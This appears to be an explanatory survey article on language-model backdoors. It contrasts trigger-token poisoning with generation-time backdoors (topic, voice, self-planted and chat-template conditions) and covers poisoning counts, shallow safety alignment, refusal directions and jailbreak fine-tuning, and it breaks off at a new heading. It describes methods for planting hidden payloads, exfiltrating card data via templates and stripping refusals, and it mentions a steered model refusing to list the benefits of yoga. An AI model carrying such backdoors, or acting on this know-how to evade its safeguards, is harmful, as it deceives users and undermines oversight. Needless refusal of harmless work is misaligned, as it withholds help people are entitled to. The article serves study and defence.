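# Generation-time backdoors in language models, and how they differ from trigger-token data poisoning

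## Text generation, fine-tuning and trigger-token backdoors

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that stays inactive until a particular condition, called the activation condition, is met. The planted behaviour is called the payload. It might be a wrong answer or, in a "jailbreak backdoor", compliance with a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Most of the literature deals with the classic design, the trigger-token backdoor, in which the activation condition is a secret word, phrase or string of characters that the attacker inserts into the prompt. A smaller and newer body of work studies backdoors that take effect while the model is producing text and need no inserted string. These can be called generation-time backdoors, though the term is not settled, and most of the evidence on them comes from small models whose weights anyone can download.

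### One token at a time

A language model is a very large function. It takes in a piece of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The software that runs the model picks one token, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the likeliest, adds it to the text and calls the function again. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the reply, each step is a draw from $P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, and the probability of a whole reply of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

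$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For backdoors, the part that matters is the input, to the right of the bar. When the model generates the fortieth token, its input is the prompt plus the thirty-nine tokens it has already produced. Markers in the text show whose turn it is, but the same function processes all of it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model happens to sample "Sydney". The next sentences will probably describe Sydney, because the text so far makes such sentences likely. A small change early in a reply can therefore determine much of the rest.

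Training sets the function's internal numbers, which people call its parameters or weights and write as $\theta$. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, \dots, x_1; \theta)$$

where the $x_t$ are now the tokens of a training text. The sum is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next, so training nudges the weights until the training texts look likely. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote those texts, or why.

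### Safety training, fine-tuning and adapters

Developers first pretrain a language model on huge amounts of internet text, which teaches it to continue documents rather than answer questions. They then train it further on sample answers of the kind they want. Next, they collect people's judgements about which of several replies is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model until its replies score well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose taxonomy is the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. Safety training is the part of the training after pretraining that teaches the model to decline certain requests. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. Safety training makes the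 tokens of a polite "no" much more probable than the tokens of an answer after a harmful request.

Fine-tuning is the general name for further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task or a domain. A hospital might fine-tune a model on discharge letters, a software firm on its own code. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, which takes a lot of computing power for a big model. The cheaper route leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, an adapter. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), takes a table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds the product of two thin tables to it:

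$$W' = W + AB$$

Here $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 and an $r$ of 10, the adapter has 20,000 numbers, compared with a million in the original table. Adapter files are small enough to share easily, and anyone who loads one gets whatever its maker trained into it.

### Poisoned data and the secret string

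NIST's glossary defines data poisoning as an attack in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". This includes filling a training set with rubbish to make the model worse, which involves nothing hidden. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "backdoor poisoning attack" for the hidden kind, in which the model performs behaviour the attacker chose when an input follows a particular pattern. That definition fits trigger-token backdoors exactly, because the trigger is part of the input. They use a separate term, "model poisoning", for attacks that change the model's parameters rather than its data.

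To plant a trigger-token backdoor, the attacker arranges for the training set to contain two kinds of example. Ordinary prompts $x$ come with ordinary answers $y$. Prompts $x^*$ that contain the secret string come with the payload $y_b$. Training on the mixture then gives the poisoned weights $\theta_p$, which Zhao and colleagues express as

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta), y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta), y_b)\right]$$

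where $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, that is, the penalty for a mismatch. The second term teaches the payload. The first keeps everything else as it was, and the attacker needs it just as much, because a model that misbehaved on every prompt would not get past its first user. An attacker who works through data alone does not have to touch the training procedure. The developer runs it as usual, and the procedure finds weights that satisfy both terms.

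Suppose a company trains a cooking assistant on 10,000 conversations in English. Somebody slips in 200 conversations in which the user's question contains a meaningless string, S, and the answer is a good recipe in French. The trained assistant answers in English when asked about bread, but in French when S is added to the same question. S raises the probability that the first word of the reply is French. That word then becomes part of the input, which makes a French second word likely even apart from S.

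Three numbers describe such a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the attacker's content, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the payload appears once the activation condition holds:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{test prompts with S that produce the payload}}{\text{all test prompts with S}}$$

If the company tried 500 new questions with S and got French 480 times, the rate would be 96%. Performance on prompts without S is often called clean accuracy, and it would be 99.6% if the model answered 498 out of 500 in English. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, add a further check, near-trigger accuracy, which uses a string similar to the real trigger but not identical. If the model still behaves normally when given this string,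 it has learned the exact trigger and not just a reaction to odd characters.

The attacker wants a high score on all of these. A high score also means that someone who tests the assistant only on ordinary questions sees nothing unusual.

### From image patches to words

Backdoor poisoning began in image recognition. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first such attack to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Other researchers soon developed attacks that leave the labels unchanged. These usually need more poisoned examples, but they fit the realistic case of an attacker who can supply images but can't control their labels.

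Triggers are harder to hide in text than in images. A faint change to an image can go unnoticed, but text consists of discrete words, and readers can see one that is out of place. Early attacks on language models accepted this. In a 2019 attack by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues use as their standard illustration, a fixed string in the input made a text classifier return the negative label regardless of the rest of the passage. Later attacks used triggers that are harder to spot, including whole sentences, grammatical constructions and writing styles. Once instruction-following assistants appeared, the payload no longer had to be a label. For example, Wan and colleagues poisoned the instruction data of a text-generating model and needed about 100 examples to give chosen phrases a negative slant, and Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human feedback that developers use for safety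 training.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Most of this work reported poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implies that bigger models are safer. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the data, almost no one could attack a model trained on trillions of tokens.

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, at four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models got more text (about twenty tokens per parameter in the main runs). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is, and treated a rise of 50 as visible breakdown. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training,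 even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents amount to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern held for other payloads. The researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, varying the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on the rate. In fine-tuning experiments with compliance with harmful requests as the payload, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, likewise found that whether fine-tuned agents acquired a backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

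The number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the dilution. A simpler explanation, at least for trigger-token backdoors, is that clean documents almost never contain the secret string, so adding more of them teaches the model about other things but gives it little chance to unlearn what follows the string.

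*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that gibberish is a very simple payload and that 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models, so the finding about 250 documents does not show that the same number could install a complicated behaviour in one of those models. Souly and colleagues concede much of this, and they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

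In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload, a malicious command, on 92.7% of test prompts when the activation condition was an ordinary string of a kind found in users' own requests. The figure was 10.5% when the condition was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant. Both figures somewhat overstate the attack's reliability, because a prompt counted as a success if even one of 32 attempts produced the command. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough to produce gibberish, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single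 training run.

So 250 documents is enough for a crude payload, but it is not a general constant. The worrying half of the original finding still seems to hold, though, because model size has not worked as a defence within the range anyone has tested. For the ordinary string, Hu and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew, with the amount of clean and poisoned text unchanged.

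### Who could plant a backdoor

Quantities matter most to an attacker who controls only a sliver of the data. Others have a freer hand.

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some of the training examples | The other data, the training run and any later training |
| Fine-tuning customer | The examples in one fine-tuning run | The original model and the provider's own checks |
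| Distributor of a model or adapter | Data, training method and finished weights | The user's prompts and software |

Anyone who can publish on the web may be a data contributor. Dataset publishers often supply a list of web addresses rather than the texts themselves, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset, which is far more than 0.00016%. Contractors who write fine-tuning examples are also contributors, though Souly and colleagues say the practicality of that route is less well studied.

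A fine-tuning customer uploads examples to the company that hosts a model and gets back a private version. Souly and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, and their backdoors also worked there. The provider's other clients never see the altered version, so the people at risk are those who use the product the customer builds on it, or the customer's employer if the person preparing the data is the attacker.

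An attacker who distributes the model or adapter is in the strongest position, because they can poison as much data as they like, edit the weights directly, and release the file only once the attack success rate is high enough. NIST calls this model poisoning through the supply chain. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which such backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned the model for their own purposes.

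Any of these attackers who relies on a rare trigger string has to get it into the prompt. This is easy for an attacker who will use the finished system in person. Others must deliver the string indirectly, such as through a web page that an agent will read.

### Cases outside research

As far as public reporting shows, nobody has confirmed a backdoor trained into a language model in circulation outside research. This is limited reassurance, because victims see nothing to report when a backdoored model remains accurate on clean inputs.

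Data poisoning has happened in practice. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down in 2016 after less than a day of hostile messages from users. They also list mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter and a campaign that made the malware-scanning service VirusTotal misclassify a family of ransomware. These systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. None of the accounts involves a secret activation condition.

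The 2026 incidents that come closest took place on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and involved a familiar kind of malware. In May, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), a page imitating an OpenAI release reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads, a count that the attackers may have inflated. The model was bait to get people to download a script that fetched a program for stealing passwords and other data.

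The Russian-language news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes a later case. A security specialist named Düzgün searched 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers had attached a Windows trojan to the model file and altered the chat template, the text that determines how the software formats each request. A hidden instruction in the template made the model open every answer with a command that would launch the trojan if the user ran it. The instruction sat in plain text beside the weights and worked on every prompt, although to the user the result looks much like a backdoored model. Removing the instruction can leave the original weights unchanged. A tool that reads templates can find it, but such a tool can't find behaviour that training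 has spread across billions of parameters.

In one demonstration, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight model until it reliably wrote code with a serious security hole. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Because the model wrote unsafe code reliably rather than in response to a secret trigger, the attack is closer to plain poisoning than to a backdoor in the strict sense, which may partly explain why ten examples were enough.

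## What counts as a generation-time backdoor

A generation-time backdoor takes effect while the model is producing text and needs no attacker-inserted string in the prompt. The first requirement excludes almost nothing, because any backdoor in a text-generating model shows up in generated text. The second therefore mostly determines what counts, but the attacks that meet it can have little else in common. It helps to sort them by where the activation condition sits and where the payload appears.

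### Six places for the activation condition

Take the cooking assistant again. An attacker could keep the payload, an answer in French, and move the condition somewhere else.

| Where the condition sits | The assistant answers in French when... |
|---|---|
| An inserted string | the question contains S |
| The meaning or style of the input | the question is about soup |
| The model's own text | its previous reply recommended butter |
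| Settings and conversation structure | the user asks for a long answer, or reaches the fifth question |
| A change to the model | the company has compressed the model to save memory |
| No condition at all | anyone asks anything |

A backdoor whose condition is an inserted string is a trigger-token backdoor. An attack with no condition, as in Paxton-Fear's demonstration, is plain poisoning. Conditions in the other four places make generation-time backdoors, at least in a broad sense. A stricter definition would also exclude the soup example, because the topic of a question is part of the input even if nobody inserted it.

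Conditions based on meaning can be specific. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test model that abandons the user's request and quotes the villain Voldemort, but only when the user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone. Another test model turns romantic when the user shows acute emotional distress. When the condition lies in the model's own text, the user's message can look the same whether or not the backdoor is active. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a single word in an earlier reply weakens the model's internal refusal signal for an identical request. The condition can also be a requested length or language, or quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision.

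Some attacks use a trigger that the model suggests and the user then types. In *The Invitation Trap* (2026), the model ends a normal first reply by recommending a relevant, slightly advanced concept, and the payload appears if the user asks about it. Because the model picks a concept to suit the conversation, there is no fixed word for a filter to block.

The payload usually appears in the visible answer, where a reader might notice it. It can also appear in the model's intermediate reasoning, in a command that an agent runs, or in text that one program passes to another. In those cases, someone who checks only the final answer may see nothing wrong.

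### Planting a backdoor and activating it

Data poisoning is a way to plant backdoors, which can have different activation conditions. The 200 poisoned conversations in the cooking assistant's training data could have taught it the soup condition or the butter condition instead of S. So both generation-time and trigger-token backdoors can come from poisoned data. They differ in what happens after planting and in what the poisoned data looks like.

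| | Trigger-token backdoor | Generation-time backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Who activates it | The attacker, or someone who passes on the attacker's string | An ordinary user, the model's own output, or whoever configures or modifies the model |
| What the prompt shows | The string, which may look out of place | An ordinary request |
| What the training data shows, if the attacker poisoned it | A string that keeps turning up next to the payload | Ordinary requests, with a payload that recurs under some circumstance |
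| What a defender must search for | A word, phrase or character string | A topic, an earlier reply, a setting, a modification, or some combination of these |

These are typical cases, and the right-hand column isn't always better for the attacker. Suppose the condition holds in one ordinary conversation in 1,000. A tester who reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations will meet it at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A meaningless string would practically never come up. An everyday condition therefore exposes the backdoor to more testers as well as more victims. The tester still has to recognise the payload, which is easy if it's a French recipe but may be hard if it's a slightly hostile paragraph about a politician.

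Searching deliberately is harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible three-token strings. That is far too many to try one by one, but they can at least be listed, while nobody can list every topic, tone and situation. Testing related meanings may still help a defender find a condition based on meaning. In the Voldemort model, the detection method flagged ordinary talk about Harry Potter and obsessive talk about other fictional series as abnormal, at about six and five standard deviations respectively from the norm for harmless text, although neither was the actual condition.

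### "Triggerless" and other disputed words

The conventional definition of a backdoor attack requires a trigger carried by the input and a backdoor embedded in the model. *BELT* (2023), a paper on attacks that evade backdoor defences, uses this definition. Researchers have no agreed name for attacks that don't fully fit one part or the other, and the term "triggerless" has caused the most confusion.

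*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that is literally triggerless. It targets classifiers and uses dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. The attacker trains the classifier to return a chosen label when particular neurons are off, so whether the backdoor activates during a prediction depends on chance, not on the input. The attacker adds nothing to any input and can adjust how often the chosen label appears by changing the dropout rate.

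*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses "triggerless" for backdoors that respond to a topic, a style or a sentence structure. These are all properties of the input, fixed before the model generates any tokens, so someone with a log of prompts could in principle find every prompt that activated the backdoor. The dropout attack would leave no such evidence in the log. One of the paper's own examples, an attack by Pan and colleagues, even involves rewriting sentences into a distinctive style, so an attacker may still have to alter the text. The paper seems to use "triggerless" to mean "without a fixed trigger word", which is a sensible category, but the name is misleading.

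"Syntactic" is also used inconsistently. Chen and colleagues treat a syntax-level condition as a structural pattern and count it as triggerless. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) call an attack syntactic when specific tokens activate it, which is the opposite of triggerless.

Papers classify AutoPoison, a method of poisoning instruction data, in different ways. Chen and colleagues list it among the attacks with a single fixed trigger. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe the instruction AutoPoison teaches as global, applying to every input. On their reading, it has no activation condition, so it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense.

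### A topic as the condition

Virtual prompt injection, the attack that Yan and colleagues introduced, is probably the best-known case of a condition made of meaning. The attacker chooses a topic and an instruction. On that topic, the model should respond as if the instruction stood at the end of the user's question. If $X_t$ is the set of questions on the topic, $p$ the instruction and $\oplus$ the joining of two texts, the intended behaviour of the model $M$ is

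$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The instruction is "virtual" because it never appears in the prompt. The training data doesn't contain it either, only ordinary questions with slanted answers, so the model has to learn the rule that connects them.

Yan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca 7B, a small open assistant fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. When they poisoned 1% of the examples, or 520, the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%. For OpenAI it rose from 6% to 72%, and for abortion from 10% to 32%. Fifty-two examples were enough to reach 40% for Biden. The quality of answers to general questions hardly changed. Adding the same kind of questions with clean answers, as a control, had little effect on sentiment, so the slanted answers caused the shift,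 not the extra attention to the topic.

Poisoning worked better than openly giving the model the same instruction. When the researchers added the negative instruction to questions about Biden, the clean model gave negative answers to only 11% of them. They attributed this to its limited ability to follow such instructions. In a second experiment, the condition was a request for Python code and the payload was a harmless extra line. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3% of answers to Java problems, which suggests that the model had learned the condition fairly precisely.

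Virtual prompt injection fits the broad definition of a generation-time backdoor, since ordinary users activate it and no attacker touches the prompt. However, Yan and colleagues say in a footnote that "targeted poisoning" is the rigorous term and that they use "backdoor" loosely. They later explain that the trigger is part of the core meaning of the input. In practice, a user asking about Biden can't remove the trigger and still ask the same question, as they could if the trigger were a strange string.

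The poison could be detected even though it contained no strange string. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the training examples and discarded those with low scores. This removed most of the poison in most settings, because an answer that follows an instruction missing from the example tends to fit its question badly. The filter was less successful against slants in either direction on abortion and positive slants on Biden. Asking for unbiased answers at the time of use did almost nothing to reduce the slanted sentiment in Alpaca.

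### When the model's builder plants the bias

Yan and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add only a little data to someone else's training set. Das and colleagues study an attacker who builds the model and can poison as much of the data as they like. They ran over 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They compared two token-triggered attacks with three topic-triggered ones, including virtual prompt injection, on the same three topics and at poisoning rates from 5% to 100%. Another language model scored the negativity of each answer, and they converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13.

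Negative bias was easier to plant with topics than with tokens. Token-triggered attacks had average scores between 0.17 and 0.22, and topic-triggered attacks between 0.21 and 0.48. Virtual prompt injection accounts for most of the difference, with 0.37 in its basic form and 0.48 in a variant that puts a normal answer before the slanted one. It was the only attack trained on answers written by GPT-4, a more capable model. When Das and colleagues planted a topic condition by ordinary fine-tuning on Llama's own answers, the average was 0.21, about the same as for the token-triggered attacks. A third topic-triggered method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reached 0.26 to 0.29, but in some runs it cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 0.46 to about 0.2. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that topics make better conditions than tokens, because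 much of the difference may come from better training data.

Positive bias barely changed, with the most favourable result at 0.10, only 0.03 below the starting point. The model was already friendly about all three topics, so it had little room to become friendlier. Das and colleagues add a second explanation, which is that the original model assigned lower probability to their positive training answers than to the negative ones, so training had to change the model more.

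It is also unclear whether the most heavily poisoned models have a backdoor at all. At a poisoning rate of 100%, no clean examples remain to teach the model when to behave normally. Das and colleagues measured negativity on the chosen topics and tested general ability with multiple-choice questions. Neither measure would detect a model that had become negative about every topic.

One defence compares the suspect model with a clean second model. It removed most of the bias with little loss of ability, but it needs both models in memory. Another defence retrains the suspect model without using a second one. This considerably reduced the model's general ability and left virtual prompt injection fairly strong.

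### A voice as the condition

The condition can also be who is speaking. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models to misbehave whenever one speaker talked, whatever that speaker said. The attacker needs access to the fine-tuning process and some public recordings of the target, but does not need access to the deployed system.

In the simplest test, the payload replaced the transcript with a fixed phrase. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper-medium produced the phrase for 90.2% of new recordings of the main target, an actor, and for 1.7% of recordings of other people. Another recognition model, Nvidia's Parakeet, reached 97% with no false activations on the same test. Success depended heavily on the target, and Whisper averaged between 49.9% and 67.7% with four others. Language models that take audio directly were less selective, and the smaller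 of two Qwen models produced the phrase on 26% of clean recordings in one benchmark.

This voice-triggered backdoor needs no inserted string, but the voice is part of the input, so a strict definition would group it with the soup question. Unlike a topic, however, the voice doesn't appear in a transcript of the conversation, so a defender whose filter reads transcripts cannot detect the condition.

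A backdoor's payload can affect systems beyond the model that contains it. Krčo and colleagues trained speech models to append an instruction to transfer money to transcripts of the target's speech. They then passed the transcripts to unmodified agents in a simulated banking environment, where the instruction looked like the user's own request. Whisper inserted the instruction in 93.2% of the target's recordings. When the instruction was present, agents built on four commercial models made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases. With transcripts from the smaller Qwen model, one agent reached 94.8%, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 87.5%.

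The attack on Whisper is fragile, because further fine-tuning on clean speech cut its success rate to 2.3% or less. Fine-tuning was less effective on Qwen, where training on one general speech dataset lowered the average success rate for two targets only from about 46% to about 32%.

### A backdoor outside the weights

Malicious chat templates test the other half of the conventional definition, that a backdoor is embedded in the model. The altered template in Düzgün's Hugging Face case had no activation condition, but a template is a small program, so it can include one. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add a hidden instruction only when the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase. They did not change the weights or the training data. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes another chat-template attack that needs no training.

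Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models with a clean template and an altered one, each with and without the phrase. Accuracy on factual questions averaged about 90% with the clean template and no phrase. It fell to 15% with both the altered template and the phrase, while either one alone changed it by less than two percentage points on average. Many of the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. In a small test with a shopping agent, the altered template was triggered by words that appear on any checkout page. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the attack's success rate ranged from 19% to 69% across three models.

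Whether this attack is a generation-time backdoor depends on whether "the prompt" means the user's message or the full text the model receives. The attacker picks a fixed phrase that the intended victims are likely to type themselves, so nobody has to insert anything into their messages. When that phrase appears, the template adds the attacker's instruction to the model's input, and the model follows it as it would any other instruction. Virtual prompt injection, by contrast, makes a model act as if such an instruction were present. It therefore makes more sense to call this attack a trigger-phrase backdoor in the software package than a generation-time backdoor in the model.

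A defender has to inspect the template to find this kind of backdoor, because testing the weights with a clean template will reveal nothing. Replacing the template removes the backdoor completely. Fogel and colleagues report that Hugging Face's automated scans raised no warning about the altered files. A user can compare a downloaded template with the original developer's version, but a mismatch alone doesn't prove an attack, because many organisations customise templates for legitimate reasons.

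## How a refusal begins, and how fine-tuning can make it fail

A model generates a refusal token by token, so the refusal can fail at its opening or in its continuation. Some training makes refusals fail on every request, whereas a jailbreak backdoor makes them fail only when its activation condition holds.

### The first few tokens

Most refusals begin with one of a few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two open-weight chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model from Google began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

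These openings strongly affect the rest of the reply. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do the thing, and a model can learn that pattern from pretraining alone.

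Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. It can make a refusal the likely opening and leave almost everything after the opening as it was. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its pretrained version at every position $k$ of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

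Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over every token the model could produce next. $D_k$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. For both Llama and Gemma, $D_k$ was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues named this pattern shallow safety alignment.

An extreme case shows the weakness. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

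$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor to 0, the product is 0 even when the second factor is 1. The model then looks perfectly safe until something else supplies the first token. Llama-2-7B-Chat was less extreme, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when its reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it contained the first forty.

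Neither main stage of safety training does much to teach a model to refuse after it has begun to comply. In the first, people write sample answers, but they don't write ones that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In the second, the model is scored on replies it generates itself. If it already opens with refusals, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scoring rarely corrects what comes after one.

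Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the missing kind of example, replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. The share of harmful replies that the model continued fell to 2.8% when it was given the first five tokens and 4.5% when it was given the first forty. The quality of its ordinary answers dropped only slightly. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though in several cases less so than before.

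These measurements are from models released in 2023 and 2024. Later work assumes this weakness and examines what happens deeper in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal evidence of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on. This evidence is strong in the model's internal state at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, but much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even when it has the information it needs to stop.

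*ShallowDefend* (2026) replaces the stock apology with a written assessment of the request and then a safety decision, which still comes early in the reply. In a model trained this way, the difference from the untrained version spreads across the assessment and is largest near the decision. How shallow a model's alignment is therefore depends on its training, so the 2024 figures may not hold for a newer model.

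### A direction for refusing

Researchers have also looked for refusal inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

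$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $r$, is the refusal direction. A difference between averages shows only a correlation, so the researchers tested whether $r$ causes refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing $r$ from a model's internal state largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding $r$ made it refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model with $r$ added declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "potentially harmful".

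Removing the direction did not eliminate all refusals. On a second benchmark, the altered Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when given only the request, but with 22.6% when the prompt also included Llama's default safety instructions. The equivalent instructions made little difference to a Qwen model of the same size, whose default prompt is much shorter. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the prompts didn't fully explain the difference between the models.

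Later studies suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't perform. Typical pairs of directions had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model phrased the refusal.

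Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect: models stopped most of their safety refusals but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they couldn't fulfil for other reasons. So the single direction works well for turning safety refusals up or down, but it doesn't capture everything that leads a model to refuse.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two further corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025, not the team that wrote the backdoor survey) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

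Because of this separation, an attacker can make a refusal fail by weakening the link between the model's knowledge of what is harmful and its reply, without erasing that knowledge. A self-written trigger can also weaken this link.

### What fine-tuning changes first

Fine-tuning can break that link within a few updates to the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The original model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests. That rose to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

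Shallow alignment helps explain why fine-tuning can break refusals so quickly. Safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, making a compliant opening very unlikely. When the model is then fine-tuned on compliant answers, the loss is highest on those first tokens, so their probabilities change most. The later tokens are already fairly likely once a compliant answer has begun, so the model has less to learn from them.

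Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. Fine-tuning on an ordinary set of dialogue summaries raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's rate stayed at about 2% with the same data. In jailbreak-tuning, an attacker deliberately fine-tunes a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

If the damage is concentrated in the opening of a response, protecting the opening should help. Qi and colleagues penalized changes to the model's probabilities during fine-tuning, much more heavily for the first five tokens than for the rest. With this penalty, Llama gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, instead of 88.9%, and Gemma to 1.9% instead of 81.6%. Both models still learned harmless tasks about as well as without the penalty.

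### Starting a refusal and finishing it

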